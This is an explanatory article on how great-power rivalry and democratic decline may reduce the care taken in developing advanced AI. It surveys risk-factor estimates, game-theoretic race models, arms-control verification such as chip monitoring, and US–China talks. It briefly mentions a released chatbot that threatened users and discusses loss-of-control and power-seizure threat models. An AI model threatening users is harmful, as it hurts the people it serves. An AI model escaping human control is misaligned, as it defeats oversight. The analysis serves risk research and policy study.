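# How democratic decline and great-power rivalry affect the safe development of advanced AI

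## The claim and what safe development requires

Developing advanced AI safely depends partly on engineering and partly on politics. Some researchers argue that governments and companies are less likely to do it safely when democratic institutions weaken or when the major powers grow hostile to one another. In this debate, safe development means building advanced AI so that people do not lose control of it and no small group uses it to seize power.

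Most of the worry is about frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and the superintelligence it may lead to. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. The main technical task is alignment, or making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Alignment is only part of safe development, because a perfectly aligned system would help its owner even if the owner wanted to rule a country without elections.

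Democratic decline is a lasting weakening of free elections, civil liberties or the checks on those in power. In one form, executive aggrandizement, an elected leader gradually removes the checks that courts, legislatures, agencies and the press provide. Great-power rivalry is military, economic and technological competition between the strongest states. *Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse, 2018) counts the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as great powers, while other analysts drop Britain and France and add India. For AI, the most important rivalry is between the United States and China.

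Democratic decline and great-power rivalry can occur separately, although people who worry about one tend to worry about the other. In the 1960s, Congress secured the vote for Black citizens in the American South while the United States and the Soviet Union aimed nuclear missiles at each other. Hungary's democracy declined after 2010 while the country belonged to the European Union and NATO. More recently, the US democracy score has fallen, but Washington and Beijing also held a dialogue in 2026. The two conditions would also do damage in different ways, because rivalry gives a government or company a reason to hurry, while democratic decline removes the judges, legislators and reporters who might make it slow down.

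The converse claim is that AI harms politics. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) proposed in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that existing AI already shifts power between states, corporations and citizens, for instance through facial recognition, and that such shifts could raise the chance of catastrophe even without superintelligence. They also suggested that Western alarm about China's progress could feed a sense of an arms race, and that the race could discourage both safety precautions and international coordination. That last step, from rivalry to carelessness, is the original claim, while the earlier steps concern AI's effect on politics. Both claims may be true, in which case they form a loop, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A study showing that chatbots spread false stories about elections would not show whether a weakened democracy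 builds its chatbots less carefully.

### Risk factors and how to measure them

The usual vocabulary for claims of this kind comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord defines an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", wording that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopt. This includes extinction and permanent dystopia. A risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of a catastrophe, whether or not it causes one directly. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines the opposite, a security factor, as a condition that lowers that chance.

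Ord took the idea from public health. Researchers who study the global burden of disease sort ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also ask how much of it would vanish if nobody smoked. Smoking cuts across the list of diseases. Ord measures a risk factor's contribution the same way:

contribution = total risk as things stand − total risk if the factor were at its minimum

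In *#72* (2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Toby Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris that ruling out great-power war for the century would reduce total existential risk by about a tenth. He puts that total at one in six over the next hundred years, so great-power war contributes about one in sixty, or a little under two percentage points. Unaligned AI is the largest single item in his total, at one in ten. That figure combines even odds that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a one-in-five chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

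Ord presents these estimates as judgements. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of critical reading notes, lists the great-power estimate among claims that the chapter supports poorly or not at all. The notes also quote his other examples of a risk factor (a breakdown in the international order) and of security factors (strong institutions and peace between great powers). He gave no matching estimate for democratic decline, so only the great-power half of the claim starts with a number. He did not revise his figures when he returned to the subject in February 2024. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the intensifying race between AI companies was bad, the new attention from governments was good, and the overall picture for AI was mixed.

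An example with invented numbers shows what the measure requires. Suppose there are 1,000 ways the coming century might go. In 400 of them the great powers are hostile to each other, and AI causes a catastrophe in 100 of those, or 25%. In the other 600 the powers get along, and AI causes a catastrophe in 60, or 10%. The total risk is 160 in 1,000, or 16%. If hostility fell to its minimum, so that the powers got along in all 1,000 futures, and if the 10% rate held in all of them, the total risk would be 10%. Rivalry would therefore contribute 6 percentage points of the original 16%.

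That second "if" is where the trouble lies. Suppose the thing that actually produces catastrophes is a sudden leap in AI capability, whatever the state of diplomacy. Of the futures with a leap, 30% end in catastrophe; of those without, 5% do. And suppose leaps and hostility tend to occur together:

| Catastrophes | Hostile futures | Calm futures |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden leap in AI | 96 of 320 | 36 of 120 |
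| No sudden leap | 4 of 80 | 24 of 480 |
| All | 100 of 400 (25%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

The bottom row has not changed. How much rivalry adds to the risk now depends on whether it causes the leaps or the leaps cause it. If hostile governments rush their AI programmes and so bring on the leaps, then calm relations would make leaps rarer, and the risk would still drop to 10%. But if the leaps come first and frighten governments into hostility, reconciling the governments would not reduce the risk, because the same 440 leaps would occur and the same 160 catastrophes would follow. This second case is the converse claim, that AI harms politics, and it produces the same correlation we would expect if the original claim were true. So a correlation has to come with evidence about mechanism, that is, some reason to think that a government or company would have taken more care had its rival been friendlier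 or its courts stronger.

Contributions also overlap. Suppose the risk is 10% today and would fall to 4% if either rivalry or democratic decline disappeared, because the worst outcomes need both. Each factor then contributes 6 percentage points, and the sum of 12 is more than the total risk. This happens because Ord's measure removes one factor at a time, and removing either one already brings most of the benefit of removing the other. Adding the estimates for rivalry and democratic decline therefore doesn't give the overall effect of politics.

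Ord allows that some variables raise risk over part of their range and lower it over another part. Rivalry could be one of them, if a little competition gets governments to take AI seriously and a lot makes them reckless. The minimum is also hard to define. The absence of war is clear enough, but few people would agree on what zero rivalry or zero democratic decline looks like.

Ord himself called the idea of security factors dangerous. Almost anything good for society, including education, might count as one, and he told Wiblin and colleagues he worried that people would use the concept to justify general good works instead of work on specific, neglected risks. His interviewers also suspected motivated reasoning. That suspicion applies with some force to democracy, which most people in this debate favoured long before they thought about AI.

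### From great-power conflict to catastrophe

In 2022, Stephen Clare tried to break the great-power estimate into parts. He did most of the work while at Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors. He acknowledged having no academic background in international relations; he read several book-length reviews of the field and spoke to about 20 experts. He estimated about a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100, about a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War, and a 1% to 2% chance of an existential disaster from great-power war.

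Clare traced three pathways. Tension between the powers could make other dangers worse even without a war. A war could itself destroy humanity or wreck civilisation beyond repair. Or a war could leave the world more exposed to the next disaster, or let the victor lock in its rule permanently. He thought the aftermath accounted for very little of the risk. He estimated the chance of a permanent lock-in after a war at one in 10,000, multiplying a 1% chance of global totalitarian takeover by a 1% chance that the takeover would prove unbreakable.

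More than 99% of the risk in Clare's model came from weapons that do not exist yet. He gave better than even odds that someone invents a transformative military technology this century. If war breaks out, he put the chance of its use at 30% to 70%, and the chance that its use causes existential catastrophe at 0.5% to 25%. With the chance of invention set at one half, the low estimates multiply to less than 0.1% and the high estimates to nearly 9%. Clare expected some of his inputs to change by a factor of ten with further research. Several of the academics he consulted disliked the model, partly because it has no feedback loops, even though new weapons can raise tension as well as result from it.

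For AI, the most important thing about the model is that it leaves out the first pathway, tension short of war. Clare excluded it because he was too unsure of its size, and he was also unsure whether it raises or lowers risk. Hostile states find it harder to cooperate against shared dangers (he cites reports that the United States and Russia stalled a treaty on autonomous weapons), and fear of a rival pushes them into risky military technology. But he concedes that tension could make the world safer, because a divided world tries a greater variety of policies, which makes it less likely that every state makes the same mistake, and because frightened states also invest in defences.

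Yet peacetime rivalry is the pathway that bears most on AI. Two governments or companies can race to build superintelligence without any fighting, as long as each expects the worst from the other. The 1% to 2% figure covers war but not peacetime rivalry, so it cannot serve as an estimate of how much rivalry adds to the danger from AI.

Clare's later profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Great power conflict*, takes a firmer position on this point. It treats international tension as a risk factor outright and warns that tense relations could lead countries to neglect safety in order to develop technology faster. It draws mostly on the Cold War, when the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. That history is good evidence that tension produces dangerous weapons, but weaker evidence about its net effect on risk, because the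 same tension also led Washington and Moscow to set up a direct line between their leaders after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The profile puts the chance of a great-power war by 2050 at about one in three. The 2022 figure was similar, at 35%, but it covered the period to 2100, so comparing the two without their dates is misleading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a single probability of extinction is informative only when its time horizon, its assumptions and the outcome it refers to are clear.

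### Five requirements

Asking what safe development needs, and whether peacetime rivalry or democratic decline takes it away, is more promising than refining guesses at the total, which will not settle how either condition affects AI. Five needs recur in the arguments: time and money for safety work, reliable outside information, enforceable rules, agreement between rivals, and control that is accountable to more than a few people.

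Testing a model, finding out why it misbehaves and fixing the cause all take staff, computing power and, above all, months of work. A developer that expects a competitor to release first loses ground by taking those months. Ord gives the example of Microsoft, which hurried to challenge Google's search business in 2023 and released a chatbot that threatened some of its users. He feared such races would make it harder for a laboratory to stop when it thinks its system has become too dangerous.

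Safety work is of limited use if nobody outside the project can learn the results. Legislators, regulators and voters depend on inspectors, journalists and employees who are free to speak. Even in a democracy, secrecy can keep this information from them. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might set off a reaction that would burn away the oceans. They thought this unlikely, and as far as Wiblin and colleagues could establish, nobody told the President.

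Safe development also requires acting on known dangers, so rules need an authority strong enough to enforce them against both companies and the government's own projects. This is hard even in good conditions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recall that when Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

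National rules apply only within a country's borders. If one power slows down and its rival does not, the cautious side may lose the lead, so large-scale caution needs an agreement and a way to check that both sides keep it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades. Political disputes can also end talks on unrelated subjects. 80,000 Hours notes that China broke off climate negotiations with the United States in 2022 over Taiwan.

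The fifth need, that those who control AI answer to more than a few people, would remain even if engineers solved alignment completely. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. AI systems that did the same work without ever refusing would remove that obstacle, and whoever commanded them could keep power without anyone else's consent. Courts, legislatures and elections are the usual means of preventing this, and executive aggrandizement weakens them.

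## How rivalry lowers the care taken over safety

Most formal studies of how competition reduces the time for safety work build on a short model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). The model describes an AI race, in which each side hurries to build stronger AI because it fears the other will do so first.

### A race between two teams

Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the higher score builds the AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. The losing team's precautions make no difference because it never switches on an AI.

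In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much less the team values that success than its own. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out enmity above 1, which would describe people who prefer the disaster.

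Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The difference between them is the lead. The leader would like to be as safe as possible without losing, so it has to work out when the laggard would undercut it. If the laggard stands aside, it can expect (1 − enmity) × the leader's safety. To win instead, it has to make up the lead by cutting its own safety below the leader's safety minus the lead, and that is also the most it can then expect to gain. Undercutting therefore pays when

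leader's safety − lead > (1 − enmity) × leader's safety

which simplifies to leader's safety > lead ÷ enmity. The leader can hold its safety at lead ÷ enmity, or at 1 if that is smaller, and the laggard will leave it alone. This matches the result in the paper. With a lead of 0.3:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

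In the middle row, if the leader sets its safety at 0.5, the laggard has to drop to 0.2 to draw level, which is worth 0.2 to it. Standing aside is worth the same, since 0.4 × 0.5 is also 0.2. If the leader tried 0.6, the laggard would undercut it, because winning with a safety level just under 0.3 would be worth almost 0.3, while standing aside would be worth only 0.24.

Everyone in this scenario judges the danger correctly. The leader knowingly accepts a 50% chance of disaster because taking more care would let an even less careful rival win. The leader never loses the race, so a rival can make it less careful just by being close behind, without overtaking it.

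The lead is a fraction of the time a team would save by dropping every precaution. If full precautions add ten months, a lead of 0.3 is three months. Until someone estimates how many months precautions add, the measured gap between American and Chinese models is therefore little help in judging how much caution the leader can take without falling behind.

### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is two thirds with two teams and five sixths with five. But extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that felt no need to take chances.

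The effect of information surprised even the people who built the model. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give for two teams:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, safety is highest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team can't tell whether skimping on safety would change the result, so it is reluctant to take the risk. Once teams know their own strength, the weak ones start to skimp. When they also know each other's strength, teams close in capability cut their precautions, while teams far apart feel less pressure to do so. Which effect is larger depends on the enmity between teams and on how widely their capabilities vary.

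All this assumes that the side with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption and adds a quantity called decisiveness, which measures how much a higher score raises a side's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 0, both sides are equally likely to win. At 6, a side whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77% of the time, and at 20, about 98%.

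When decisiveness is low, a small advantage makes little difference to the outcome, so neither state gives up much safety to get one. Risk is then lower if each state knows its rival's capability as well as its own, because states that are far apart learn this and compete less hard. When decisiveness is high, even the smallest advantage decides the outcome, and two states that learn they are close abandon their precautions. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9, shared knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge at a decisiveness of about 6.

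They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take. Secrecy and funding followed, and the Trinity test went ahead despite some lingering fear that it would ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, the risky period will be when everybody can see what to build next and roughly how long it will take.

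The other historical cases are weaker evidence. The United States overestimated Soviet missile numbers in the late 1950s and built quickly in response; by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. This shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up an arms programme, but not that engineers took less care with the missiles, which is what the model is about.

### When a state deploys too early

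In these models each team chooses once, whereas real governments can wait, learn more and decide again. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this repeated choice for two states, which advance by chance through three levels of technical knowledge. In each period a state can hold off, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The technology is safe at the top level. Before that, deploying it may win the contest, do nothing or cause a disaster that harms both states.

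When enmity is moderate, or when the laggard's technology gives it little chance of winning, the laggard waits to deploy unless it catches up. The shared risk is then lower while one side is clearly behind. When enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with what it already has, it deploys early, before it knows how to do so safely. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

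This complicates the simpler model's conclusion that a wider lead always helps. In that model, when capabilities are public, a competitor that falls further behind would have to accept so little safety to win that it would rather give up. In this one, a state that is behind can still try to win, and a hostile state may do so if its chance of winning is tolerable. Advocates of a large American lead, who want it to leave room for caution, are relying on China being either too far behind to gamble or not hostile enough to want to.

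Better safety technology can also increase the risk of disaster. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back from deploying their most powerful version when doing so carries a 21% chance of disaster. If engineers cut that chance to 16%, both deploy it at every stage, and the overall risk rises. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is drivers who go faster because they are wearing seat belts. Once states would deploy the technology anyway, any further safety improvement reduces the risk.

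The model's most useful finding for the claim that rivalry raises AI risk is that more enmity either increases the risk or leaves it unchanged. The effects of a closer race, a safer technology or a more capable laggard all depend on the other conditions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity in these models is high when the two sides are old enemies, but also when the technology is so powerful that losing would be ruinous. Friendlier diplomacy can reduce the first source of enmity but does much less about the second. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power may therefore race even against a friendly country.

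### Whether restraint can hold

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when this is true. In their model, two countries each choose a careful or a hurried programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking at most or all economic and military tasks. Hurrying improves a country's chance of building it first, but if either country hurries, both are harmed.

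An example with invented numbers shows how the size of the harm changes the game. Arriving first is worth 10 to a country, and arriving second is worth 2. A careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating a hurried one. If both are careful or both are hurried, each has an even chance of arriving first.

| | Shared harm of 1 | Shared harm of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 each | 6 each |
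| One hurries | 7 for the hurried, 3 for the careful | 5 for the hurried, 1 for the careful |
| Both hurry | 5 each | 3 each |

A country that hurries while its rival is careful gains an extra 2, before subtracting the harm from hurrying. If the harm is 1, each country does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is 3, a country that expects its rival to be careful prefers to be careful too, so they are in a coordination game, where the difficulty is trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence puts states in this second position, which they call a trust dilemma, because a race would risk war and loss of control, and no state that wants to survive should accept those risks.

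Racing remains a stable outcome in both columns because the model assumes that the full harm arrives as soon as one country hurries, so the other gains nothing by staying careful. This assumption is debatable, and Abraham and colleagues list it among those they would like to relax. If each hurried programme added its own harm of 3, a country facing a hurried rival would get 1 by staying careful and 0 by hurrying too, so restraint would no longer depend on trust. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, likewise finds that adding cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Abraham and colleagues also show that, when the prize for coming first outweighs the harm, cooperation over many rounds gets harder as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in any given round, because the steady benefits of careful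 work count for less.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models when two rival companies race and when they hold back. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible whenever the leader's capabilities exceed that knowledge. Each company can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and each sees what the other does. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pausing can sustain itself. Nobody has to enforce the pause, because each company knows that its rival also wants to survive.

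In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness helps, contrary to the result of Armstrong and his co-authors. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build up a large lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. The two results are compatible because knowing a rival's strength is dangerous when a team can use it only to decide how much safety to give up, but useful when the team can respond to the rival's burst of speed by speeding up too. Fudenberg and Koh seem closer to the truth on this point, since real developers adjust their plans every few months. They suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China, although they modelled profit-seeking companies, and states have other reasons to race.

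A leader could also share knowledge in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a pact in which the laggard stops pursuing the decisive technology, and the leader passes on an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The laggard gets a growing stock of useful AI without the cost of research. The leader no longer has to compete for the decisive technology, and fewer accidents occur because only one side is experimenting. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

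Paying the laggard to leave the race would work less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

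The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard affects whether they race. If everyday AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, with or without a deal. If they are worth more and the final prize is large, the laggard would race however far behind it is, and a deal may hold only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example by Stafford and Trager, a deal works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. The laggard would rather race if the lead is only one discovery, and the leader would rather race if it is three or more.

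Proponents of the AI pact cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. It offers help with civilian nuclear power to states that give up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons and only nine have, though American and other alliance guarantees also helped limit their spread, and critics say that civilian help spread weapons know-how. The parallel is shakier for AI because the same discoveries might improve both a customer-service program and a superintelligence, whereas a power station differs visibly from a bomb. The pact also works only because it keeps the lagging country dangerous, which an American president would find hard to defend to Congress.

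### What the models take for granted

Nearly all of these results depend on the assumption that safety work slows development. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states this condition explicitly, finding that countries reduce alignment to the minimum if it slows the growth of capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts that ignoring safety is faster and easier. The assumption is plausible for long tests before a release or for a pause after a bad result. It is less obviously true of work that makes a system follow instructions, since customers also want systems that do this.

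Suppose that in the two-team race, dropping all precautions gains a team only 0.3 units of capability instead of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader could then reach complete safety without falling behind, compared with a safety level of 0.3 before. Research that makes precautions less time-consuming therefore has the same effect as a longer lead. Abraham and colleagues concede that haste could even make a developer lose its lead if small accidents turned the public against AI and stalled progress.

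Competition also does much less damage to safety where rules reward care. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of drug companies, which compete fiercely to reach the market but rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators demand trials before approval, liability makes failures expensive, and doctors and patients prefer proven medicines. AI developers face little pressure of this kind, and their customers struggle to judge how safe a model is.

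The international models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what their companies do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players, though it notes that the real race may include companies and smaller states. A president, a general and a chief executive would probably each assign a different value to enmity, and the models don't specify whose value determines what the state does.

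Emery-Xu and colleagues bring in domestic politics by assuming that autocrats mind disasters less than democratic leaders do, partly because democracies seem to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, races between autocracies are more dangerous, and a democracy racing against an autocracy also cuts its safety because it expects its rival to do so. If this assumption is right, democratic decline in one country would make its democratic rivals less careful too. But the model's results depend on this assumed difference between regimes and are not evidence that it exists.

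### Experiments

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

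Before the experiment, the researchers registered their predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher and that people's taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were about equally common at maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

A later analysis of data on 338 people found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. For a player who was neither ahead nor behind and had just played safe, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds by a factor of about 1.8 or 1.9. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just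 made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, being ahead was, if anything, associated with more unsafe play.

The experiment can't show that rivalry makes people less careful, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group of people developing the technology alone. Each setback also affected only one player, whereas the worry about AI is that a disaster would affect everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han found a pattern of imitation, which could spread caution as well as recklessness.

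Language models are a poor substitute for human players in this game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested leading models on it, and on versions with more than two companies, and found that the models adopted more extreme policies than people did.

### Companies that race without a foreign rival

A company may skimp on safety because it fears falling behind China or a domestic competitor. Much the same mathematics describes both kinds of competition, so a hurried release isn't by itself evidence that great-power rivalry is causing harm.

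*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the risk that commercial competition could create without any rivalry between countries. Three companies race from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. In the model, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

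Those figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The split of the extra risk between its two causes is more informative. Companies go too fast partly because arriving first wins customers, and partly because each bears only part of the harm it might cause. The contest for customers accounts for 65% of the extra risk, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%, that share falls to 44%.

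*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about competition using a different model, in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. The paper shows that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts the total towards speed and raises the danger. In a large enough market, the model's companies race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

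In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three companies. Voluntary promises that don't limit speed don't help much either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before. Even if every company had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the starting level, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

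*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country but has much more trouble doing so across borders. If a government imposes a common rule that slows all its own companies equally, they no longer need to fear falling behind one another. But they would still fear foreign companies, and the government may come to share that fear. Foreign rivalry also undermines some domestic remedies. Gan finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead, but foreign competitors would be able to read them too.

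Great-power rivalry may do more harm by discouraging governments from regulating than by frightening engineers. How much harm it does this way depends on what a government would have done without a foreign rival. If the US government would have limited how fast all American companies could develop AI were it not for China, then rivalry is responsible for most of the extra danger in Gan's scenario. If lobbying or indifference would have prevented the limit anyway, the companies would race just as fast even if the United States and China were friends.

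## Why rival states struggle to agree, and how AI could lead them to war

A government that wants to slow its own companies without giving up the lead needs its rival to slow down too. If slowing down would make both countries safer, it is odd that they don't agree to do it. The political scientist James Fearon raised the same puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Wars are expensive, so two governments that could foresee the result would both be better off dividing the prize accordingly without fighting.

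### Why bargains fail

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 from fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon asked why governments ever fail to agree when the range of acceptable deals is so wide, and he gave two main answers.

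One reason rival states fail to agree is private information. Say A has secretly built AI tools that could cripple B's air defences, which raises its chance of winning to 85%. A now wants at least 75. B still believes the chance is 60%, so it won't concede more than 70, and they fight. If B knew about the tools, it would concede up to 95. But A can't convince B just by telling it about them, because a state without such tools would make the same claim. And if A proved its claim by showing how the tools work, B would fix the flaws they exploit.

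The other answer is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. This can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything. If whichever side attacks first wins 65% of the time, each can expect 55 from striking first, and there is no way to divide 100 so that both get 55. Both would be better off if they kept a promise not to strike, but each knows the other would gain by breaking it.

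Fearon gave less weight to prizes that cannot be divided, since states can usually compensate the loser with something else. A superintelligence that let its owner dominate everyone might be an exception.

The same obstacles hinder an AI agreement. Before accepting a limit, a government has to judge what it would gain by racing, which depends on how far ahead it is. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". An American government that believes this has little reason to accept equal limits, while a Chinese government that expected to catch up sooner would see little benefit in limits that preserved the American lead.

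States find it even harder to commit to an agreement, because a pause matters most just before someone builds a system powerful enough to make the agreement unenforceable. A state that breaks a pause to build superintelligence may escape the retaliation it would face the year after cheating on a fishing treaty. Stafford and Trager's pact, in which the leader shares older discoveries, addresses this by keeping the laggard strong enough to retaliate.

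### The cost of being inspected

The usual remedy for a commitment problem is verification, or checking that each side keeps an agreement. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that governments so often refuse it because inspections open enough to show that a state is complying may also show an enemy where the state's forces are and how to destroy them.

If the openness of an inspection scheme were rated from 0 to 10, inspectors might need a 4 to catch cheating, while anything above 6 would give away targets. The two states could then settle somewhere between 4 and 6. But if catching cheating took a 7, no scheme would be acceptable, even to a state that intended to comply. So a refusal to admit inspectors doesn't prove that a government is cheating.

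Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War. Together these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, the clearest case, Saddam Hussein's government feared that UN inspectors would help the United States locate its leaders and their guards. American intelligence did use the inspections to spy, and in December 1998 American aircraft bombed some of the units that protected the regime. The theory explains less fully why rivals arm in general, since some governments refuse limits because they expect to win.

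An agreement on AI between rival states seems likely to need a lot of openness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A trained model is a set of files that staff can copy to another building. An inspector who finds one can't tell from its size whether it will be used to write software for a bank or to look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid, and it may well be used for both.

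In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that two features determine how much this complicates inspection. If outsiders can't tell military from civilian versions, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is used throughout a country's armed forces and economy, a closer look reveals more about its other military and commercial activities. AI has both problems. An inspector who could read everything in a large data centre would see the customers' commercial secrets, possibly some military work, and the model itself, which would be worth stealing.

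Monitoring chips offers a way around some of these problems, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects made in a small number of factories. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip should occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training. Inspectors would check a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the fingerprints came from training it had declared. Inspectors could then check that the developer was following the rules without taking a copy of the model, provided both governments trusted the machines that did the checking.

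The scheme doesn't cover chips that inspectors don't know about, and a limit on computing power becomes less restrictive as developers learn to get more from the same hardware. AI may also make agreement more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions that advanced systems could help monitor arms control and might even let countries make binding commitments. But that help would come late for an agreement meant to govern how those systems are built.

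### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping decided in November 2023 to open government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 without issuing a joint statement. That November, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that people, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

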